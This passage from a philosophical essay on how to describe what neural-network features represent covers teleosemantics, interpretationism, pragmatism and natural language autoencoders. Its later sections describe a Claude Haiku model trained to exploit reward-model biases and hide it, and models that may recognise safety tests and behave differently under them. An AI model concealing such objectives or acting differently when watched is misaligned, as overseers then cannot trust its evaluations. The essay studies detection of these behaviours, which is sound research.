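Recording more firings would not help to choose a column. In teleosemantics, the choice depends on what the detector is for. The theory holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that this function comes from the history that explains why systems of this kind have that state. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a detector can have the function of indicating food even when it fires at a pellet.

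Two of the theory's leading defenders give different answers about the frog. Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer of the state, the machinery that moves the tongue and digests the catch. That machinery helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her view the detector represents food. Karen Neander looks at the producer, the visual system. Its job is to respond to things that are small, dark and moving, because an eye can react to those properties. On her view the detector therefore represents a small dark moving thing, and responding to the pellet is not a mistake. On either view the content is not "fly", because it never mattered that the insect was a fly in particular.

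Fodor objected that natural selection cannot favour one description over another if the two nearly always applied together. Where frogs evolved, snapping at small dark moving things and snapping at food were the same behaviour. The usual reply comes from Elliott Sober's example of a toy that sorts balls by size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they got there because they were small. So even when two properties always occur together, one can be a cause when the other is not. This reply rules out properties that made no difference, such as greenness. It does not settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander, because both of their candidate properties made a difference, since the frog's eye reacted to small dark moving things and its stomach needed food.

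Paul Pietroski invented a case that counts against basing content on benefits alone. Animals called kimus come to like the colour red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorfs, which hunt in the valley, so the liking for red spreads. If content depends on what made the state beneficial, the kimus' state represents the absence of snorfs, although no kimu could recognise a snorf. A defender of Millikan can accept this, but then an animal's states may represent things it cannot detect.

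Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a problem for any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of a person. The copy has no history, so on classical teleosemantics its states have no content. The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's parameters. Activations and the effects of interventions would be the same in both networks, but on this theory the pet unit would represent something only in the trained one.

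### Shea's task functions

In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution. Landau and Keren explain that on Shea's view a new Swampman would have no settled content at first, but would acquire some by learning from feedback. The theory starts with a task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. A state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this information plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system achieves the outcome.

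The word "unmediated" makes "food" the better candidate for what the frog's detector represents. The detector's correlation with small dark things explains why the frog gets fed, but only because those things are usually food, while its correlation with food explains this directly.

Shea also requires the state to correlate with the condition for a single reason. This counts against "coffee or coffins" if the latent responds to coffee for one reason and to coffins for another. If it responds to both because of the shared token, "the token 'coff'" is a simpler candidate. The requirement could also matter for the pet unit. If separate filters for dogs' faces and cats' faces feed into the unit, it correlates with pets for two reasons. A unit that responds to signs of domestic life, such as collars and sofas, arguably correlates with pets for only one.

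Shea's theory can also fit a second kind of relation, structural correspondence, which treats a system's internal states as a kind of map.

### Where would a feature's function come from?

Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that functions should be easier to identify in networks than in animals, because training optimises a stated objective. A language model's first stage of training rewards it for predicting the next token. On that basis, the coffee latent's function is to help predict tokens, which favours descriptions about text over ones about drinks.

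But developers then train most models again with different objectives. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also counts as a process that stabilises functions. People also stop using less successful models, which is a kind of selection among whole models.

Daniel Dennett's example of a drinks machine shows how a change of objective can change what an internal state represents. The machine was built to accept American quarters, and someone later moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight. In America, accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake. If the new owners keep the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the same internal state now registers those coins correctly, and accepting a quarter is the mistake. Dennett thought there was no further fact about exactly when the meaning changed. Now suppose developers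 take a classifier with a pet unit and retrain it for a vet who treats only dogs and cats. The unit's weights may hardly change, but its function could change from detecting pets to detecting dogs and cats.

Even a single stage of training may fit both descriptions equally well. If every pet in the training pictures was a dog or a cat, responding to pets and responding to dogs or cats reduced the loss equally at every step. Naming the category "pet" wouldn't settle which description is right, because the network receives only a number for each category. A theory could count the developers' intentions as part of the unit's function, but then the unit's content would depend on something that had no effect on the weights.

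We could instead look at how later layers use the feature, which fits Millikan's emphasis on consumers. Landau and Keren think mechanistic interpretability is essential because it can show which components interact to carry out a task. However, a feature may have several consumers. One part of a captioning model might use the pet unit to predict "leash", which requires a dog, while another uses it to predict "vet", which only requires an animal that people look after.

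Latents raise an additional difficulty because the sparse autoencoder computes a latent's activation, and the model's own layers never use that number. If anything has a function in the model, it is the direction in activation space that the latent picks out. The direction seems more likely to have a function when the latent reappears in nearly every training run of the autoencoder than when it depends on the random initialization.

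### Matching structures

A map can represent a city because distances on the paper match distances between places. On theories of structural correspondence, internal states similarly get their content because relations among them match relations among the things they represent. The main problem is that such matches are easy to find, since some relation among a set of states will match almost any structure of the same size. Shea therefore counts only correspondences that the system exploits, as when an animal uses relations between place cells in its brain to plan a route.

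Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested how much relations alone can reveal. Lässig trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit, and shuffled the ten output neurons. The only remaining clue was a table $G$ of the similarities between the neurons' incoming weights. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order to get a reference, $G_{\text{ref}}$, and then searched all 3,628,800 orderings $\sigma$ of a test network's neurons for the one that minimised

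$$\|G_{\text{ref}}-P_\sigma\,G_{\text{test}}\,P_\sigma^{T}\|.$$

Here $P_\sigma$ rearranges the table into the order $\sigma$, and the double bars denote the total difference between two tables. In ten test networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, this method identified every neuron correctly. Without dropout, its accuracy was 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so the difference would not have shown up in their behaviour.

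With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is symmetric and swapping the neurons leaves the table unchanged. More neurons usually make the pattern less symmetrical, which rules out more rearrangements. A distinctive pattern of relations can therefore show that a neuron stands for 3 rather than 8. But Lässig needed five labelled networks and a list of ten candidates to recover the digits. The relations also don't determine whether the neuron represents the number three or a shape with two bumps.

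Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that different models converge on the structure of reality as they improve. Its evidence is that as models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar. Landau and Keren reply that organising inputs in the same way doesn't settle what either model's states represent. They also report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which many of these effects disappeared after correcting for chance similarities, which become more common as models grow.

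### Interpreting the whole system

Interpretationists hold that a state's content is whatever the best interpretation of the whole system assigns to it. Chalmers retells a thought experiment by David Lewis in which we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about behaviour. Chalmers suggests a version for AI systems that starts from computational facts, such as the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about the environment.

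Many interpretations will fit these facts, so interpretationists add a principle of charity: we should prefer interpretations on which the system is mostly right and acts sensibly given its goals. Charity rules out interpreting the coffee latent as representing tea, since the model would then be wrong about nearly every passage. But for a unit that fires on dogs and wolves, charity can favour "dogs or wolves" over "dogs", because the network then makes fewer mistakes. Lewis's preference for natural properties can limit this bias towards broader contents, but two interpretations may still tie. Davidson compared such ties to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers record the same facts.

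In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a fictional network, SmartCredit, that gives an applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. SmartCredit learned by matching the scores that human assessors had given to past applicants, so the number could also mean that an assessor would have given her 550. If the assessors were prejudiced against people like Lucie, 550 might be correct as a prediction of their score but wrong as an assessment of her creditworthiness.

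Cappelen and Dever think that facts outside an AI system help to fix its contents, but that existing theories of this kind are too closely tied to human beings. To choose among revised theories, they suggest interpreter-centric knowledge-maximisation, which roughly means preferring the theory of content whose interpretations give interpreters the most knowledge. In Lucie's case, this would seem to favour creditworthiness as the content if the scores indicate who will repay, and the assessors' opinions if the scores indicate only those opinions. But the labels "pets" and "dogs or cats" may give an interpreter equally good knowledge about any collection in which they apply to the same pictures.

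Chalmers also points out that we may be looking for the wrong kind of content. Suppose the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it could be treating either as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to find whole propositions and the system's attitudes to them. As an example of progress, he cites Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match each name to its country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy".

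A feature's description may be wrong about the kind of thing the feature represents. A latent labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge" plausibly represents a concept, whereas one for unsafe code may represent the proposition that some code is unsafe. Templeton and colleagues also found a latent for sycophancy, or excessive flattery. Chalmers observes that this latent could be active because the model is being sycophantic, which doesn't require the model to have a concept of sycophancy. The pet unit could stand for the concept "pet" or for the proposition "there is a pet in this picture". The unit would fire in the same cases either way, but only the proposition can be true or false.

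Chalmers notes that theorists increasingly combine information with use. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those concepts, but it often leaves several candidate contents.

### Tests for representation in networks

We don't need to choose a theory before testing what most of them have in common. Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

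- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In one of Harding's examples, BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One explanation is that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Harding's approach is to train probes to find part-of-speech information, then use them to guide interventions. If erasing the information makes BERT's judgements worse in general, BERT was using it. If changing "verb" to "noun" in the activations for "waltzes" corrects the judgement, that supports the explanation.

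In a later version of the paper, Harding describes an incorrect representation as one that leads the later layers to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. By this standard, the coffee latent's response to coffins would look like an error if the later layers then processed the funeral as though it involved drinks. But the steering results suggest that the response is useful.

The misses on Cyrillic Serbian are harder to assess because, as Harding notes, theories disagree about whether unusual inputs can cause genuine misrepresentation.

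*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes claims about what a model represents less general. It also drops the Misrepresentation condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) drops it too, as redundant for its purposes. They may be right that we can recognise a representation without this condition, but to say what it represents, we still need some way to tell errors from correct responses. Otherwise the disjunction problem returns.

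Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, offers a simpler definition. Part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active during every addition and the network can no longer add without it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts this definition for latents.

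The definition excludes units that merely correlate with a concept, but it can accept the wrong description. Freiesleben mentions that a network may learn to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If wolves always stand in snow in the photographs and huskies never do, a snow detector activates on every wolf, and removing it stops the network from recognising them, so it satisfies both parts of the definition for "wolf". The description "wolf" is shown to be wrong only when the network is given a picture such as a wolf on grass, where the detector does not activate.

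When two descriptions agree on every input, no picture can distinguish them. Harding treats a property as a set of labels, one of which is the true label for each input. "Pet" and "dog or cat" give the same label to every photograph from the animal shelter, so every probe and every intervention on those photographs has the same result for both.

### Must everything a network computes be a feature?

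These theories are about states that represent something, but much of a network's computation may not use a separate state for each thing we want to describe. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network represents everything it computes as directions in activation space, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the entire computation. The evidence mainly supports the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

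One objection is that some useful states may have no meaning in terms of the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter's value has a clear role in the program, but someone who looked only at the inputs that accompany the value 7 might find no pattern. Any description they wrote of that value would be misleading, even if it scored well.

Another objection is that systems can know things without having a state that represents them. Dennett discussed a chess program whose designer said it thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's moves, but no part of the program represented it, because the tendency came from many other rules working together. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. If a language model's tendency to flatter people is tacit too, a search for the latent that represents it may find nothing,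 or find a latent with a narrower role.

A feature's role may also vary with context. Suppose a latent fires most strongly on plural nouns in legal documents, but a later layer uses it in all kinds of text to choose between "is" and "are". "Plural nouns in legal documents" describes its strongest activations, but not its effect on the verb choice, for which "plural" is the better description. If a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, the feature may have no single description that is right in every context.

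Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is sceptical for a different reason. He accepts that networks represent things in the functional sense, since their internal states affect behaviour. But he argues that the available evidence doesn't justify a general belief that individual units correspond to individual aspects of the world. He compares networks with highly idealised models in physics, such as one that predicts how fluids flow by moving points around a grid, even though the points don't correspond to particular parts of a real fluid.

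Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. The counter can have a determinate content, such as "seven steps completed", if we allow descriptions that refer to the computation itself. We can deal with varying roles by stating which task or later layer a description concerns, though this makes the description less general, as *Representation in large language models* describes. Duede's argument predates much of the work on latents in large models, and it is compatible with good evidence for some particular units. Tacit knowledge is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a network by listing its features, but much less of a problem for describing the features it does have.

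### Could content be coarser than our words?

Features may also have content that is less specific than our descriptions. The frog snaps the same way at flies, beetles and pellets. If nothing else in the frog distinguishes them, there may be no fact about whether the detector represents food or small dark moving things. On this coarse-content view, a state's content is no finer than the distinctions the system can make. An English description has to use one phrase or the other, so it attributes to the frog a distinction that only we make.

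One way to make this precise is to identify a content with the set of possible situations in which it is true. Chalmers mentions this approach for representations that lack the structure of a sentence, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. Then "this is triangular" and "this is three-sided" express the same content, and neither is more correct, as with the two temperature scales. "This is a pet" and "this is a dog or a cat" still express different contents, because only the first is true of a pet hamster.

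If a feature represented whatever situations make it fire, it could never misrepresent anything. A defender of this view can limit the content to the distinctions the system makes when it is working properly, but that requires an account of working properly, which theories of function were supposed to provide.

The view also seems wrong about people. Someone who can't tell gold from fool's gold can still have beliefs about gold. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. People there use the word "water" for that liquid, while people here use it for H₂O, even if neither group could tell the two apart. Chalmers responds that mental states also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. For interpretability, the description "the clear liquid around here" may often be as useful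 as "water".

A defender of coarse content can reply that people, unlike frogs, can borrow distinctions from experts and from a shared language. Language models are a less clear case. They learn from text written by people who could tell gold from fool's gold, and Chalmers thinks they arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use. A latent for gold might therefore have a content finer than any distinction the model could make itself, while a unit in an image classifier probably wouldn't.

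On the version of the coarse-content view that uses possible situations, switching off the neurons for corners or edges could show how a network detects triangles, but "triangular" and "three-sided" would still be equally correct descriptions of what the unit represents.

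## Is the best description the most useful one?

"Triangular" and "three-sided" may be equally correct descriptions of a unit, but someone who labels it still has to choose one. Pragmatists choose the description that best serves their purpose. A modest pragmatist does this only when the facts about the network don't settle which description is best. A more ambitious one thinks "the best description" just means the most useful one.

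### Questions, patterns and glosses

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argued that such questions contain a contrast. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates this by asking why Adam ate the apple. "Nobody else was there" explains why Adam ate it rather than someone else. "He is watching his diet" explains why he ate the apple rather than some pie.

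Suppose the pet unit fires on a pet cat but not on a flamingo or a feral cat. "It's a dog or a cat" explains why the unit fired on the pet cat rather than the flamingo, but only "it's a pet" explains why it fired on the pet cat rather than the feral one. Someone whose pictures never include feral cats can use either description.

Räz doubts that every request for an explanation has a contrast, and warns that a contrast can hide what most needs explaining. For example, people who ask what they could change to get a different decision from an algorithm are not asking whether it was the right algorithm to use. The question "What does this feature represent?" has no obvious contrast. A pragmatist could call it incomplete, but many people who ask it would disagree.

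Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" connects usefulness with description length. Dennett considers a pattern in data real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every item, even if the description contains errors. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells switches on and off according to a simple rule, and small shapes called gliders seem to move across it. Someone can predict the grid much faster by tracking the gliders than by applying the rule to every cell, but will sometimes be wrong when a glider hits something. Dennett thought two people could accept different amounts of error for the sake of simplicity, see different patterns in the same data, and both be right. If so, "pets" and "dogs or cats" could each describe a real pattern in a unit's activations, with different exceptions.

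Frances Egan takes a pragmatic view of content. On her account, the core of a theory of vision is the mathematical function that the visual system computes, such as a smoothed rate of change in brightness across an image. Saying that the result represents edges adds a "gloss", which connects the mathematics to what we wanted to explain, how the animal sees objects. Her view would allow "food" as the gloss when we are explaining how the frog survives, and "small dark moving thing" when we are explaining how its eye works. For a neural network, researchers can get the mathematical part of the theory unusually easily, because they can read the parameters. "Pets" and "dogs or cats" would then be two glosses on a function that we already know exactly.

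### Labels for different jobs

A label can help someone predict when a feature fires, predict what steering with it will do, or find a fault in the model. The best label for one of these purposes may be poor for another. For the latent that fires on business competition and promotes words about war, the label "business competition" is better than "war" for predicting when it fires but worse for predicting what steering will do.

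To help find a fault, a label has to make the reader suspect the right cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to describe Opus's internal states. The descriptions suggested that Opus was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The label "about to write in Russian" would have predicted the reply just as well, but the idea of a hidden first language led the researchers to suspect the training data. There they found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were still in the original language.

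Descriptions that pick out the same thing can still lead a reader to different conclusions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

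"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. From "the state where Dallas is", a reader can infer how the model got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A reader can't infer this from "the Lone Star State", which also means nothing to someone who doesn't know the nickname. Šekrst and Geld therefore think that only "the state where Dallas is" explains the feature's role.

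But this preference depends on the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Houston, the same feature would presumably be active, and "the state where Dallas is" would wrongly suggest that Dallas had something to do with the answer. "Texas" is less informative about either prompt but wouldn't mislead anyone. So a description that helps explain one answer may be a bad permanent label for the feature.

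### Judging methods by practical tasks

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one small network, then asked whether having so many matters. From a pragmatic point of view, it may not, if the explanations help people predict the network, control it or make decisions. They see this attitude in Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues, who had found that an intervention can work through a parallel route. Wu and colleagues argued, in part, that the resulting explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model.

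Méloux and colleagues say that clarifying the purpose of the explanation resolves the dispute, but I think this resolves only part of it. Someone who wants to control the model can accept their reply, but someone who wants to know which pathway the model normally uses still doesn't have an answer.

In 2025, many researchers began to judge whole methods by their usefulness. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders. A later paper argued, in response to AxBench, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, so the ranking isn't settled.

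These comparisons make sense if the goal is to steer a model or detect harmful requests. But they are little help in deciding how to word a label, since a linear probe can detect harmful requests without anyone describing a feature.

### Training a model to write descriptions

Unlike auto-interpretation, some newer methods give the activations themselves to a language model trained to describe them. These methods usually describe a model's whole state at one token rather than a single feature, but they still require a choice between equivalent descriptions.

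LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations where an instruction, such as telling the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, fixes the answer in advance. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the surrounding text. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), activation oracles can recover secret information that researchers had trained into a model.

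The training answers determine the oracle's wording. If they always use "pets", the oracle will learn to output "pets", and nothing in training favours "dogs or cats". Simple rewordings of the question also changed the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a set of correct answers. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the vector. The verbaliser's reward is

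$$r(\mathbf{h},z)=-\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial way of writing. So the descriptions are in ordinary English because of the summaries and the penalty, not because English gives the best reconstruction.

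After this first stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60 to 80 per cent. The descriptions also did better on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83 to 86 per cent. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training.

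### Can reconstruction choose between equivalent descriptions?

Unlike scores based on concept vectors, reconstruction doesn't have to give equivalent descriptions a tie, because the reconstructor reads the words. When all vectors have a standard length, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the reward as

$$r=-2\,(1-\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathrm{AR}(z))).$$

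Suppose the reconstruction from "a pet" has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original vector, and the one from "a dog or a cat" has a similarity of 0.88. The rewards are −0.20 and −0.24, so "a pet" gets the higher reward.

The winning phrase could be evidence about the model under study. The reconstructor starts as a copy of that model's early and middle layers, so its state after reading "a pet" may resemble how the model represents pets. But training then changes both the verbaliser and the reconstructor, and they only have to agree with each other. If the verbaliser happened to describe a vector as "a dog or a cat" throughout training, the reconstructor would learn to turn those words back into that vector. The winning phrase might then reflect a convention between them.

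The wording of a description doesn't seem to matter much for reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and found only small drops in reconstruction quality. This is some evidence against a hidden code in the descriptions. It also suggests that reconstruction quality gives little guidance on how to phrase them.

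Šekrst and Geld object more generally that scoring a description by reconstruction does not test whether every part of it is true. In their example, a description says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to identify the state. If the part about bad news adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it would not lower the score. If it does change the reconstruction, the reward depends on whether the vector moves closer to the original, not on whether the model is softening bad news.

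An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports this. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so the reconstruction carries some information about truth. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that a claim can help by being nearly right. Both trends were noisy. All the claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

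*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a method that could compare "pets" and "dogs or cats". It derives a direction from each candidate phrase alone and ranks the phrases by comparing those directions with the activation, so the verbaliser doesn't have to mention both phrases. As a check, it keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in a different activation to see whether the ranking changes. If "pets" ranked higher, that would show only that the phrase is closer to the activation by this measure. We would still need a reason to think that the closest phrase gives the right content.

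### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help to find a fault in a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models that developers use to rate a model's answers. The model learned to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that these were biases of reward models.

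Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. Typically, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description that linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on similarly generic data didn't help. They had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias.

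"Chocolate in recipes" is a good description of a feature, but it didn't reveal why the model kept adding chocolate. However, the two methods described different parts of the model's activity, so this wasn't a comparison of two labels for the same feature. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which may have favoured a method that produces whole sentences. The choice of layer also made a large difference, as feature descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

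### Evaluation awareness or suspicious text?

Safety tests are much less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the AI news site Transformer reported Anthropic's finding that the model's representations of concepts like "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. Transformer took this to mean that the model was learning to recognise when testers were setting it up.

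The descriptions "fake or suspicious content" and "evaluation awareness" have different implications for safety. If a feature represents awareness of being tested, the model may behave worse when it thinks the situation is real. If it represents suspicious content, the model should react to a scam email from a real user as it does in the tests, and its caution might carry over to at least some real cases.

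Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes experiments that inhibited representations of evaluation awareness. They tested the effects in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations. Such experiments can show whether a representation affects behaviour, but they may not show which label is right. The representations might instead track suspicious content, for example, and a model that stopped noticing such content might also become less careful.

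A commentary, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, relies on evidence that doesn't need a label. It points out that Sonnet 4.5 also improved in situations where it lacked the context to know it was being tested. It concludes that awareness of testing probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement, though it had some effect in many places.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran more detailed tests of the label on Claude Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test or benchmark. They then checked whether this measure changed as expected under three manipulations:

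- **Tests and real use:** The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. By comparison, it was 4 per cent on coding conversations from real use (2 out of 50), and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.
- **Steering:** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar control prompt. Adding this direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
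- **Realism:** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they argue that the results would have been the same if the state represented how artificial a prompt is, or whether it looks like a benchmark. This seems right about the realism test, since making a prompt more realistic also makes it less artificial.

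The evidence against "suspicious text" is somewhat stronger. The comparison with real use included conversations that Anthropic's systems flagged as harmful or as attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Those conversations should look suspicious, yet the measure generally stayed low on real conversations. The steering direction also came from an explicit statement about testing, not from strange formatting.

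"Benchmark formatting" is harder to rule out. The researchers said they had most difficulty separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only mention a task's format. They counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, because SWE-bench is a coding benchmark, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". The automated grader agreed with them 97 per cent of the time, so it applied their distinction well, but the model may not make the same distinction. A better test would use real requests that look like benchmarks, such as exam questions students paste in for help. If those raised the measure as much as real benchmarks do, "benchmark formatting" would be the better label.

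### Useful but wrong

The evaluation awareness case also shows that a description's usefulness can depend on its purpose. A developer who wants to know which tests look least realistic could use either "evaluation awareness" or "benchmark formatting", but one deciding whether to trust the results needs to know which label is right. A pragmatist can accept this and say that each purpose has its own best description, but then the feature may have no single best description.

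A false description can also be useful. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbaliser described a text as mentioning a particular book of Korean historical records. The text didn't mention that book, but it was about such records, so the description would still have told an auditor roughly what the text was about. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for general themes and not relying on individual claims.

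A false description of what the model is doing is harder to catch. In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the descriptions captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model's internal state could instead be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer. All three labels would be equally useful for steering, but possibly no more than one is true.

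Sometimes a description succeeds only because the reader fills in what is missing. "The Lone Star State" helps someone predict the answer "Austin" only if they already know which state has that nickname and what its capital is. A language model that scores descriptions also has a great deal of knowledge, so a high score may partly reflect what the model already knew.

A verbaliser can also add information, because it is itself a language model and can guess things that the activation doesn't contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses results in which descriptions reflect the verbaliser's own processing rather than that of the model under study. One partial remedy is to test for information that is hard to get by asking the model under study. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native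 languages. It checks whether Qwen3-8B, the model under study, can name the writer's native language when given the essay and asked in 32 different ways. If the model can't, but a description of its activations reveals the language, the description is less likely to be a good guess from the text.

### Are useful descriptions objective?

Räz identifies two threats to the objectivity of explanations. One is that they might depend too much on the person who receives them. People must be able to grasp an explanation, but if each person's sense of understanding decided what counts as one, anything could count. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon similarly objected that van Fraassen's theory doesn't sufficiently restrict which facts can be relevant to an answer.

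Explanations can also leave out or distort facts. The complete history of a model's output, including all the training data and every parameter, would be accurate but far too long for anyone to understand. So people simplify, and each simplification makes the explanation less accurate. For example, the label "pets" is easier to understand than "pets" with a list of forty exceptions, but less accurate.

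A pragmatist can answer the first threat by saying that our interests determine which question we ask, but not its answer. Räz gives the example of someone who asks which small changes to their data would have reversed an algorithm's decision. The answer depends on the algorithm, even though the person chose the question because of their interests. Similarly, someone at the animal shelter may care only about predicting the unit's response to the shelter's own photographs. For that purpose, "pets" and "dogs or cats" objectively work equally well. If they start to care about hamsters, the unit's response to a hamster will determine which description is better.

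In response to the second threat, Räz suggests that people at least say when an explanation is simplified, but notes that later writers often omit the warning. Something like this happened with natural language autoencoders. The technical paper warned about false claims, but the title of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), described the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the announcement mentioned errors, but say the press then wrote about revealing AI models' actual thoughts.

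Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does. Researchers would mark the second part as a hypothesis until they had tested it by intervention. Šekrst and Geld say this argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of explanation. Even a pragmatist who only wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal needs a description that is right about the goal.

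A pragmatist often can't avoid asking whether a description is true by asking whether it is useful instead. This is especially hard to avoid for evaluation awareness and hidden goals in real models, where nobody can check the description against a known answer. A developer who trusts a wrong label may not find out that it was useless until after the model is deployed.
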